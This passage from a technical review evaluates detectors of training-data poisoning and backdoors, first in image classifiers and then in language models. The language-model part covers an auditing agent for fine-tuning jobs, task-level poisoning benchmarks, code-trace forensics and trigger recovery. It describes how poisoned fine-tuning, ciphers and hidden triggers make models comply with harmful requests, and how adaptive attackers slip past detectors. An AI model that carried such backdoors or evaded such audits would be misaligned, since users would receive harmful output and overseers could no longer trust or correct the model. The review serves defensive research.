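Dey and Islam conclude that AUC is unreliable even for deciding which of two detectors is better. That is a little strong, because on the two pairs where Confident Learning came out ahead, it led by 0.008 and 0.002, and each of these AUCs has a standard error of around 0.004. A more cautious reading is that the AUCs didn't distinguish the detectors even though the difference between them was very large.

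Some of their other reversals are too small to be strong evidence. A smoother version of neighbour disagreement had better detection scores on the dog attack but left 56.9% attack success instead of 53.6%. Dropping the trimming step from the prototype detector lowered its average precision but also lowered attack success, from 25.7% to 23.0%. Over three training runs with the same number of deletions, the trimmed detector's result had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so gaps of this size could be luck, although the gap between 25.7% and 67.3% is too large to be.

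Average precision isn't enough either, since neighbour disagreement and Confident Learning had almost the same average precision in the table, but attack success differed by 14 points. Perhaps some wrong labels do more than others to plant the backdoor, so it matters which ones a detector misses.

### From deletion to attack success

Whether an attack still works after deletion depends on the poison that remains. In the attack on dogs, neighbour disagreement caught 67.7% of the wrong labels. That left about 480 of them, 1% of the training set, and the attack still worked more than half the time. In the attack on trucks, it caught 91.3%, leaving about 130, and attack success fell to 8.6%.

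Other experiments have found that removing a sizable share of the poison may achieve little. *PiDAn* (2022) used spectral signatures to delete the most suspicious 15% of two poisoned datasets. This removed less than half of the poison from the ImageNet dataset and less than 30% from the traffic-sign dataset, and attacks on the retrained models still had a high success rate.

The number of deletions can matter more than the quality of the ranking. In *TraceGuard*, when 20% of the data was poisoned, deleting a fixed 5% left an attack success rate of 97.6%, while deleting 20.07% left 4.0%. Even a perfect ranking, with an AUC of 1, would have removed only a quarter of the poison at the 5% cut. The right amount to delete also depends on the attack. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) filtered data for a model that matches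 pictures with captions. Deleting the top 1% was enough for a patch trigger, but other triggers required 5%.

Better detection can also stop paying off. This table sets Dey and Islam's count of pictures that could take the target label without standing out from their neighbours, mentioned earlier for dogs and trucks, beside the results of the prototype detector:

| Attack | Pictures that could pass | Average precision | Attack success without deletion | After deletion and retraining |
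|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Cars as trucks | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cats as dogs | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dogs as cats | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection gets steadily harder down the table, but attack success is the same in the last three rows. The count distinguishes only zero from non-zero, and even that distinction is based on a single attack with a count of zero, although 29 of the 90 pairs have that count.

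The ranking of detectors changed once the attacker knew about them. Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's scoring code and allowed only label changes that would score below a limit. When the attacker was avoiding the prototype detector, that detector found 1.4% of the wrong labels, while plain neighbour disagreement found 58.5%. Neighbour disagreement is also harder to avoid. Under the same limit, the attacker could plant only 5 labels that escaped it, compared with 579 for the prototype detector.

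In a related test, the results after retraining again differed from the detection results. One detector caught 45.0% of the planted labels and the other 28.4%, but attack success after retraining differed by only about two points, too little to distinguish from luck with three runs. Deletion lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points with either detector. However, making the attack stealthy had already weakened it considerably. The figures imply that it succeeded less than 30% of the time before any deletion, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary version. A stronger attacker might do better, because this one could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to.

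### Measures to report beside AUC

The TPR at a fixed low FPR shows whether the top of the ranking is accurate. Carlini and colleagues recommend it after examining a simple attack that guesses an example is a member of the training data when its loss is low. The attack was right 60% of the time, but its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%, and it was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. It was mainly good at recognising examples that had not been in the training data. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks that both had an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, and one of them found far more members at very low FPRs. Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, so that the region below an FPR of 1% is visible.

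How low the FPR should be depends on the size of the dataset. One alternative is to calculate the AUC only for FPRs up to 10%, but that range still includes thresholds where a trainer would discard a tenth of the clean data. An FPR of 0.1% requires an even larger clean sample than the 1% FPR discussed earlier.

Precision at the defender's budget is the share of poison among the examples that the defender will delete or inspect. In the neighbour-disagreement results above, it was 46% for the attack on trucks and 37% for the attack on dogs. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that TPR at a low FPR does not account for how rare the positives are. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1% has a precision of 89% if 1% of the data is poisoned, but only 7% if 0.01% of it is poisoned.

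Researchers disagree about how much to rely on precision when comparing detectors. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* argues for using it when positives are rare. Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because those don't depend on the number of positives, which is often unknown. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show mathematically that average precision isn't generally superior when positives are rare, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. In a dataset with one large attack and one small one, average precision might mostly reflect how well a detector finds the large one.

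People disagree about whether to report TPR at a fixed FPR or precision for poisoned data mostly because they use the numbers for different purposes. TPR at a fixed FPR is better for comparing results across datasets with different amounts of poison, while precision is better for deciding whether a particular clean-up is practical. The tester should calculate precision for several plausible fractions of poisoned data, since the defender doesn't know the true one.

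The AUC is undefined on clean datasets, so they need a separate test for false alarms. Tamang found that activation clustering flagged none of 4,708 clean chest X-rays in any of five runs. TraceGuard did worse, deleting good data from clean datasets.

The most direct way to test a detector is to remove the data it flags, retrain the model, and measure how often the attack still succeeds. This also takes the most compute, because each measurement requires a full training run, and one run per detector isn't enough when results vary by several points. For a large language model, testers will probably have to retrain a smaller model and hope the result carries over.

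Attack success should be reported with accuracy on clean data, because deleting nearly everything also stops an attack. Alex and colleagues tested a defence that reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to a low level, but it removed so much data that the model's accuracy on clean pictures fell to chance. Smaller losses matter too. In Dey and Islam's test, SPECTRE stopped the attack on trucks almost completely, but it deleted 10,000 pictures, compared with 2,981 for the prototype detector, and the resulting model was 1.3 points less accurate.

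Attack success after retraining is easier to interpret when compared with the rates for two other models. The first is retrained after deleting the same amount of data, chosen in some other way. TraceGuard includes this comparison to separate the effect of choosing well from the effect of training on less data. The second is trained on clean data from the start. A network trained on correct labels already classifies 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so when the prototype detector reduced attack success from 94.7% to 24.3%, it removed about 79% of the increase caused by the attack.

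## What have tests on image data found?

Most published tests use small images and old attacks. Abad and colleagues reviewed how 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 evaluated their backdoor defences. Over 73% relied on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two most common attacks, a patch and a faint overlay, date from 2017, and none of the top five is newer than 2021. Clean-label attacks were rare. The review's introduction says that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, but by its own count 58% of the papers did.

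Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). They kept every defence at its default settings, which probably made some look worse than they are. They measured attack success after each defence, not the share of poison found, so a poor result could come from the detection or from what the defence does afterwards.

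Even without any defence, two of their attacks, Narcissus and AdvDoor (which adds one noise pattern to every poisoned picture), succeeded less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 2% on ImageNet-1K. Narcissus was the only clean-label attack, so only the CIFAR-100 results show how the defences perform against clean-label poison that works.

### Small classes and large amounts of poison

Spectral signatures did badly on CIFAR-100. This table gives averages over the attacks and network designs. The second column is calculated for dirty-label attacks, assuming that all the poison comes from other classes and goes into one target class.

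| Poison in the dataset | Poison in the target class | Attack success after the defence | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 83% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 95.3% | 46.5% |

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the dataset doubles the size of the target class, and half of it is then poison. Tamang's test showed that this is too much for spectral signatures to work, and only the 0.5% row has a smaller share. On ImageNet-1K, where a class is about 0.1% of the data, even 0.5% poison would make up five-sixths of the target class. The attack success rate there was between 83% and 98% after the defence.

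Some of the rise in attack success would have happened anyway, because more poison also makes an attack stronger. The review gives undefended attack success only as an average over all the fractions, so we can't tell how much of the rise this explains. The first row shows the effect of running spectral signatures on a dataset with no poison. Undefended networks averaged about 80% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, so the defense lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

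Incompatibility Clustering, which looks for groups of examples that don't help the model learn the rest, failed on the easiest attack. A plain patch on CIFAR-100 still succeeded 93.8% of the time. A defence that handles difficult attacks may therefore miss a simple one.

Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data, performed very differently on two datasets. On ImageNet-1K it kept attack success at or below 0.7% for the patch, overlay and warping attacks, with accuracy of about 71%, as good as that of undefended networks. On CIFAR-100 its models were only 9–13% accurate, with or without poisoned data. Testing Metasift on only one of these datasets would have given a misleading impression of how well it works.

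Single results from this study also need some caution. When Abad and colleagues repeated one patch attack ten times on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of them.

### ASSET and CT miss opposite attacks

Gao and colleagues compared their detector, Telltale, with ASSET and with CT, another detector from 2023. CT trains a network on the suspect data mixed with randomly labeled clean pictures. The random labels stop the network from learning the ordinary classes, so if it still consistently predicts the label of an example from the suspect data, that example is probably poisoned.

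The comparison used CIFAR-10 in three conditions. In the first, Narcissus poisoned 0.05% of the data. In the second, a source-specific backdoor made the model classify planes as cars when the picture contained a white square. This attack needs mislabelled planes (2% of the data) and *cover* pictures (another 4%), which show other things with the same square and keep their correct labels. The cover pictures teach the model to ignore the square on anything but a plane. The third condition had no poison.

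| Detector | Narcissus: TPR / FPR | Source-specific: TPR / FPR | No poison: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 90.7% / 1.5% | 73.4% / 37.5% | 37.0% |
| CT | 12.0% / 8.3% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Telltale | 95.5% / 0.6% | 97.6% / 0.5% | 1.2% |

ASSET and CT are complementary on these two attacks. CT was barely better than chance against Narcissus. It caught three of the 25 poisoned pictures (12%), and flagging pictures at random at the same FPR would have caught two. This may be because the Narcissus trigger is built from features of the target class, so the random labels would disrupt the trigger along with the class. ASSET did better than chance on the source-specific attack, but at its FPR of 37.0% it would wrongly flag about 18,500 pictures in a clean dataset of 50,000.

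CT would flag about 3,300 of those pictures. Gao and colleagues call this negligible, but it seems like a lot for a dataset with no poisoned pictures. Telltale would flag about 620.

Telltale also did well in a wider set of tests. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.9% of pictures with a patch, 99.8% with an overlay, 97.3% of the WaNet pictures and 97.2% of those from ISSBA, the input-specific attack by Li and colleagues described earlier. The FPR was never above 0.23%. For the patch, the TPR stayed between 98.3% and 99.5% as the poisoned fraction rose from 0.5% to 5%. Telltale missed 67 of the WaNet pictures, but 40 of those may matter less because the backdoored model didn't put them in the target class.

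The Narcissus result is uncertain because the test had only 25 poisoned pictures. The gap between Telltale and ASSET is about one picture, and if Telltale caught 24 of 25, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from 80% to 99%. An FPR of 0.61% means that about 305 clean pictures are also flagged, so only about 7% of the flagged pictures would be poison.

Telltale's designers also ran these tests themselves, under conditions they chose, which happen to be ones where each rival has a weakness. They did not rerun spectral signatures, SPECTRE or activation clustering, and relied instead on the ASSET and CT papers, which had likewise compared rivals with their own methods. Telltale also depends heavily on its exact procedure. Without the step that compresses each loss trajectory, its TPR against a simple backdoor fell to 85% and its FPR rose to 35%. It still worked on other data, with a TPR above 98%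 on 200-class and 1,000-class versions of ImageNet and 99.2% on traffic signs.

### Several attacks in one dataset

A large web dataset could contain poison from several attackers, or from one attacker who tries several methods. Alex and colleagues tested this with seven attacks on CIFAR-10, first one at a time and then all together. Five were dirty-label attacks: a patch, a single altered pixel, an overlay of random noise, an overlay with a dimple pattern, and a change to the picture's frequencies. The other two, Narcissus and an overlay of stripes, were clean-label. When combined, the seven attacks poisoned about 8% of the data. No picture carried more than one trigger, but two attacks could have the same target class.

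They repeated the test with six of the attacks on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes of unequal size, and with five on Imagenette, about 9,500 training pictures from ten easy ImageNet classes. They tuned the defences on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings for the other two datasets. The table gives average attack success with one attack at a time, then with all the attacks together.

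| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% → 81% | 74% → 89% | 74% → 73% |
| Activation clustering | 66% → 83% | 60% → 89% | 47% → 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 22% → 46% | 51% → 81% | 44% → 31% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81% → 64% | 45% → 86% | 71% → 33% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 51% → 67% | 70% → 82% | 58% → 25% |
| Poisoned Sample Sensitivity | 82% → 75% | 76% → 88% | 71% → 45% |
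| Frequency Analysis | 10% → 75% | 61% → 74% | 74% → 73% |
| Neural Cleanse | 56% → 81% | 10% → 89% | 66% → 51% |
| Causal Backdoor Defense | 10% → 15% | 12% → 10% | 17% → 26% |
| BaDLoss | 4% → 8% | 33% → 10% | 13% → 19% |

Six of the eight defenses compared with BaDLoss did worse against combined attacks on CIFAR-10, and seven did worse on GTSRB, but six did at least slightly better on Imagenette. Alex and colleagues conclude that combined attacks are substantially harder to defend against, but that is true of only two of their three datasets.

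Some of the low figures came with a loss of accuracy. Frequency Analysis's figure was 10% against single attacks on CIFAR-10, but average accuracy was 33%. With Causal Backdoor Defense, accuracy fell to 37% on GTSRB.

On GTSRB, part of the change came from the attacks themselves. The single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the others, which accounts for about half of the 30-point rise for spectral signatures. The other half came from the patch, which spectral signatures removed when it was the only attack (0.6% attack success) but not when the others were present (92%).

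On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures also became much less effective against two attacks when all seven were present. The dimple overlay's success rate rose from 2% to 100%, and that of Narcissus rose from 34% to 95%. Activation clustering had stopped only the frequency attack, and it no longer stopped that one with all seven present.

Alex and colleagues suggest reasons that follow from the detectors' assumptions:

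- Two attacks on one class leave activation clustering with three groups and no clean split.
- Two attacks on one class may point in different directions, and spectral signatures follow only one.
- One quickly learned attack can fill Anti-Backdoor Learning's whole quota of low-loss examples.
- Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger in each class and compares the classes with one another. If many classes have a trigger, none stands out.

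They checked the last of these, and Neural Cleanse indeed found nothing on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. The first two apply only where attacks share a target class. If seven attacks are each assigned one of ten classes at random, the chance that at least two share a class is 94%, but that alone wouldn't explain why a detector failed on nearly every attack.

BaDLoss had the lowest average attack success on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, only Causal Backdoor Defense was slightly lower, with much worse accuracy. But BaDLoss deletes 40% of the training data, while the versions of spectral signatures, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation in this test delete 15%. When BaDLoss deleted only 20% of CIFAR-10, average attack success was 60%, higher than with spectral signatures at 15%. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come largely from deleting more data. On GTSRB the advantage is real, since BaDLoss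 left 48% attack success after deleting 10% of the data, compared with 81% for spectral signatures.

BaDLoss deleted so much of the GTSRB data, only about a tenth of which was poisoned, that at least three-quarters of the deleted pictures were clean. It caught 95.1% of the poison, but it also deleted 25.5% of the clean pictures in the largest classes and 52.5% in the smallest. Average accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 94.8%, but an average can hide a larger drop on rare signs.

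### The same attack on different datasets

An older comparison, *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023), shows how much results can change between datasets. It tested activation clustering against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The paper used the method to screen pictures sent to a trained model rather than to clean the training data, but the method looks for the same trace in both cases.

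| Attack | CIFAR-10: TPR / FPR | GTSRB: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.5% / 31.1% | 0.3% / 8.8% |
| Overlay | 100% / 30.7% | 0% / 5.7% |
| Clean-label patch | 100% / 31.2% | 4.8% / 5.4% |
| WaNet | 99.2% / 32.4% | 0.4% / 25.9% |
| ISSBA (input-specific) | 99.9% / 34.2% | 99.1% / 17.5% |
| IAD (input-specific) | 83.0% / 31.3% | 43.9% / 10.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector found nearly all the poisoned images but also flagged almost a third of the clean ones. On GTSRB, it found almost none of the poisoned images from four of the six attacks. All six attacks had success rates above 91% on both datasets, so weak attacks can't explain the difference.

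Activation clustering can also work better on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. Alex and colleagues tested it against a small patch and found that it reduced the patch's success from 90% to 0.2% on GTSRB, but only from 93% to 87% on CIFAR-10. Jebreel and colleagues, who found the opposite, used different networks and different amounts of poison. They also changed the network along with the dataset, from a ResNet-18 to the smaller MobileNetV2.

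The choice of layer probably matters more than the pictures do. Activation clustering normally uses a layer near the end of the network, but Jebreel and colleagues found that poisoned and clean pictures often differ most in an earlier layer, before the trigger has made the poisoned pictures' features resemble those of the target class. When they ran activation clustering on features from the layers they had identified, its TPR for the patch on GTSRB rose from 0.3% to 96.3%, and its FPR fell slightly.

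They tested another detector, SCAn, which describes each picture's representation as a class identity plus ordinary variation, and looks for classes that contain two identities. On CIFAR-10 it caught 96.6% of the pictures poisoned with an ordinary patch, but only 0.02% of those from the clean-label attack. It caught 84% of the pictures poisoned by the IAD attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on GTSRB. Their own method caught at least 91% of the poison in all 12 tests, but they ran the comparison themselves, as the designers of Telltale and BaDLoss did.

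### Results against predictions

This table collects the clearest success and failure for each detector. An arrow shows attack success before and after the defence.

| Detector and dataset | Works on | Fails on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CIFAR-10 | Noise overlay: 100% → 2% | Patch: 93% → 89% | Alex and colleagues |
| Spectral signatures, GTSRB | Patch: 90% → 1% | Noise overlay: 99% → 97% | Alex and colleagues |
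| Activation clustering, CIFAR-10 | Frequency trigger: 100% → 1% | Noise overlay: 100% → 100% | Alex and colleagues |
| Activation clustering, GTSRB | ISSBA: TPR 99%, FPR 17% | Patch: TPR 0.3%, FPR 9% | Jebreel and colleagues |
| SCAn, CIFAR-10 | Patch: TPR 97%, FPR 1% | Clean-label patch: TPR 0.02%, FPR 5% | Jebreel and colleagues |
| ASSET, CIFAR-10 | Narcissus (clean-label): TPR 91%, FPR 1% | Source-specific backdoor: TPR 73%, FPR 38% | Gao and colleagues |
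| CT, CIFAR-10 | Source-specific backdoor: TPR 97%, FPR 2% | Narcissus: TPR 12%, FPR 8% | Gao and colleagues |
| Metasift, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 | Patch, overlay and WaNet on ImageNet-1K: at most 0.7% attack success | Narcissus on CIFAR-100: model accuracy below 10% | Abad and colleagues |
| BaDLoss, CIFAR-10, seven attacks at once | Patch: 92% → 2% | Stripes (clean-label): 45% → 34% | Alex and colleagues |
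| Telltale, CIFAR-10 | All six attacks tested: TPR at least 95%, FPR at most 0.6% | None found | Gao and colleagues |

The predictions for detectors that follow the loss during training mostly held on CIFAR-10. BaDLoss cut the success rate of every dirty-label attack to about 3% or less when it was the only attack, and it also stopped Narcissus. It did less well against the striped overlay, a clean-label attack. The network may rely on that attack's trigger only weakly, since the attack was the least successful of the seven without any defence. The predictions held less well on GTSRB, where the noise overlay, a dirty-label attack, still had a 67% success rate against BaDLoss when it was the only attack.

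The assumptions left it unclear whether Telltale could catch input-specific triggers, but it caught both ISSBA and WaNet. ASSET's success against Narcissus fits the assumptions, since that trigger strongly affects the loss.

The results differ most from the predictions in the dirty-label column, where spectral signatures and activation clustering should have been most reliable. Each missed at least one fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 and another on GTSRB, and the missed attacks differed between the two datasets. Too much poison in the target class can explain the failures on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, but not the one on CIFAR-10, where patched images made up only about 9% of the target class. The results from Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the network's last layers had already mixed the features of poisoned images with those of clean ones. If so, the prediction must be made for a specific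 layer and network as well as an attack family.

Input-specific triggers were not reliably harder to find either. On GTSRB, the only attack that activation clustering caught almost completely was ISSBA, which uses such triggers. This may be because a network represents all of the different triggers in much the same way. None of these four studies included a label-only attack.

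## What have tests on language-model training data found?

Poison is harder to find in text than in labelled pictures, partly because most chatbot training data isn't divided into classes that a detector can search. The poison can also be a topic or a writing style instead of a fixed string, and each poisoned example may look harmless by itself.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, give an example of the last problem. They mixed ten examples that teach a model to obey any request into 990 ordinary ones, then ran OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for harmful text. The filter flagged none of the ten, so a reviewer who checked only flagged examples would have read only ordinary ones. It flags about 11% of the dataset that the ordinary examples came from, including a passage about people's fear of death.

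### An agent that audits the data and the model

AI companies let customers fine-tune some models on their own data, and an attacker can use this service to remove a model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an *auditing agent* to check each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the new model. The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools to read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and run Python code. It can also test the model with 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to a suspected attack. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The score applies to the whole job, so it doesn't show which examples to delete.

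Reading the data helps the agent figure out how to question the model. In one audit, the agent read three examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher.

The test covered five harmless fine-tuning jobs and eight attacks, with 20 audits of each. The attacks were:

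- two that make a model comply with harmful requests when a particular instruction comes first
- two that teach it a cipher, one of which hides the message in lines of poetry
- the mixture of ten obedience examples and 990 ordinary ones
- two based on insecure program code, one of them with a trigger phrase
- one based on subliminal learning, using number sequences written by a misbehaving model.

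This table gives the detection rates for some of the tool sets:

| Tools | At 0% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 5% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions, examples and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus a summary of the dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
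| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The main result is a detection rate of 56.2% at an FPR of 1%. Of the 160 audits of attacks, 90 gave a score of 9 or 10, as did one of the 100 audits of harmless jobs. Counting only scores of 10 would remove that false alarm but leave just 10 detections, so the result depends heavily on a single audit. The last two rows show the same problem. They have the same AUC and almost the same detection rate at an FPR of 5%, but very different detection rates at 1%.

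One false alarm in 100 harmless audits would be compatible with a true FPR of about 5% even if the audits were independent. They aren't, because they cover only five fine-tuning jobs. Egler and colleagues also picked the threshold and the best set of tools using the same audits they report. A detection rate of about 60% at an FPR of 5% is probably a safer summary.

With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. It did worst on subliminal learning, and when it did catch that attack, it was often suspicious of the wording of the prompts rather than the numbers. It also found the poetry cipher harder than the other cipher, which replaces one letter with another. The agent mostly missed the ten obedience examples until it could get a summary of the whole dataset. It gave some of its highest average scores to the insecure code with a trigger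 phrase. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude had read about such attacks in its own training data, in which case this attack was already familiar to it.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable. A model fine-tuned on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. The fine-tuning data contained no attack, but the agent was right that the model had become less safe.

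Repeating the audit improved detection. In one version, ten agents audited the same fine-tuning job, and another agent read their reports and investigated further. This group detected 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent, using only training examples and questions to the models. A single audit with these tools cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a company could afford to run several.

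### Poison that depends on the task

In *task-level poisoning*, a type of task, such as writing a poem, triggers the planted behaviour, whatever the poem is about. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of these attacks. They fine-tuned 12 publicly available models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task. The poisoned answers all mention something the attacker chose, such as Guatemala.

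The benchmark varies what the answers mention (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name) and whether they always mention the same one or any member of a category. It also varies the number of mentions and the length of the answer. Across 16 versions of the poem attack, the models put the chosen content into 38.8% of their poems on average. With the most effective version for each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%. Checking answers to other tasks or scores on standard tests of ability would not reveal the attack, because the content appeared in only about 0.5% of those answers and the scores changed by about one percentage point.

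A data detector could probably find the poisoned examples in this benchmark, although Sun, Suri and colleagues call them indistinguishable from clean ones. The ten poisoned examples are the only ones from their task, and when the planted word is always the same, it appears in capitals. A fair test of a data detector would need clean examples of the same task as well.

An auditor who has only the finished model can't look for such clues. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, designed an audit for this situation. It starts with a *localisation* stage, which looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The auditor has prompts for 141 tasks and gives them to both the fine-tuned model and the original. At each position in an answer, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the two models' distributions are p and q, the difference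 between them is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½(p + q)

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p ln(p/m), summed over all tokens. The difference is 0 if the models agree exactly and ln 2, or about 0.69, if no token is possible under both. A task's score is the average difference over its prompts, and the audit keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, so a *detection* stage then samples 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and searches them for strings of up to six words that the original model never produces. If the fine-tuned model uses one of these strings in at least 60% of its answers, the audit reports poisoning and names the task.

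The experiments covered 108 poisoned versions of each of two models, with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples:

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation puts the right task in the top three | 73 of 108 | 81 of 108 |
| Detection finds poison when told the right task | 64 of 108 | 68 of 108 |
| The full audit reports the right task | 56 of 108 | 61 of 108 |

About half of the attacks were weak. In 53 of the Llama models, at least 60% of the answers to the target task contained the planted content, and the audit reported the right task for 45 of those 53. This agreement is partly expected, because the audit also uses 60% as its threshold. The audit flagged one of 30 clean models, but with so few models the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 17%.

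The auditor needs access to the original model, both models' most likely next tokens with their probabilities, and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. The list is the hardest requirement to meet. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean and flagged the wrong task for the other eight.

Running the detection stage on every task gave worse results. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, since each extra task is another chance for a false alarm. It also named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned models, because other tasks often crossed the threshold too. The localisation stage therefore helps mainly by limiting the search. It works less well when harmless fine-tuning covers many similar tasks. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the audit named the right task for eight when the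 clean data came from 20 tasks, but for at most two when it came from 40 or 100. Having the localisation stage keep ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight.

The localisation stage also worked on topic-conditioned steering, like the Joe Biden attack described earlier. For six of seven poisoned models, it ranked the targeted kind of request first out of 14. A published scanner that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger flagged two of four models that had a trigger phrase, but none of 18 models with task-level poison, which has no phrase to reconstruct. Localize-and-Detect, by contrast, would probably miss most trigger phrases, since its prompts wouldn't contain them.

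### Tracing a harmful output back to the data

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, start after an attack has succeeded. A coding assistant has suggested insecure code, a user has reported it, and the company wants to find the training files responsible. Their tool, CodeTracer, has the training files and the reported suggestion. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 describes what is unsafe about the suggestion, ignoring details such as the names of variables.
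2. A smaller model compares the unsafe code with every part of every training file, and CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the closest match.
3. GPT-4.1 reads each of those files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The main tests used 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack. Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Deleting the files it flagged reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less.

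These miss rates aren't comparable with those of a blind detector, which has to allow for many possible attacks and for the possibility that there was none. CodeTracer is used when something is known to have gone wrong, and it starts from an example of the planted behaviour. In terms of the mixture argument, it has to look for only one kind of example, so it doesn't have to accept false positives from all the other kinds. The drawback is that it can't be used until the model has given a user harmful code.

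Gao, Quan and colleagues also tried some blind methods on the same task: a program that scans code for known flaws, a language model acting as a judge, and clustering. All were ineffective. Ten other tracing methods, several adapted from different problems, used the harmful output but still missed between 17% and 100% of the poisoned files.

In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files, an FPR of 0.05%, which the paper rounds to 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. A person could still easily check 60 files. GPT-4.1 read only 500 files, so the FPR could not have gone much above 0.6%, however badly it judged them.

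Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three kinds of insecure code are common in ordinary programs. A low false positive rate is therefore impressive only if the clean files include similar code. Some of them probably do, since they were randomly sampled from popular GitHub projects. Some false positives may even be useful, because insecure code written by an honest programmer can also teach a model to write insecure code.

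### Inspecting the model when the data shows nothing

Draganov and colleagues found that word-frequency and judge filters that stop standard poisoning did not stop one covert kind. Audits of the finished model sometimes identified that attack, but they worked less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Inspecting the model can help because poison with no visible trace in the data still has to change what the model does.

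In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study how much a defender can learn from the model alone. They released about 800 backdoored language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some answer harmful requests after a trigger, some classify harmful requests as safe, and others become negative, either in general or about one person. The triggers include a single word ("pls"), a phrase, a group of names for Joe Biden and a slangy writing style. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

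They tested several ways of recovering the trigger:

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | Adds each of about 24,000 candidates to a set of prompts and ranks them by attack success | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17 |
| Prompt search | Changes a string step by step to make the unwanted answer more likely | Never found the trigger |
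| Prompt search aimed at the behaviour | Does the same, while also pushing the model's internal state towards the behaviour | Never found the trigger |
| Curvature scan | Measures how much each candidate disturbs the link between the model's weights and its refusals | Found the trigger 42% of the time |

The look-up result is optimistic because the testers put the real trigger among the candidates. This is fair for a single-token trigger, since a defender could try every token in the model's vocabulary. It is less fair for a phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, far too many to try.

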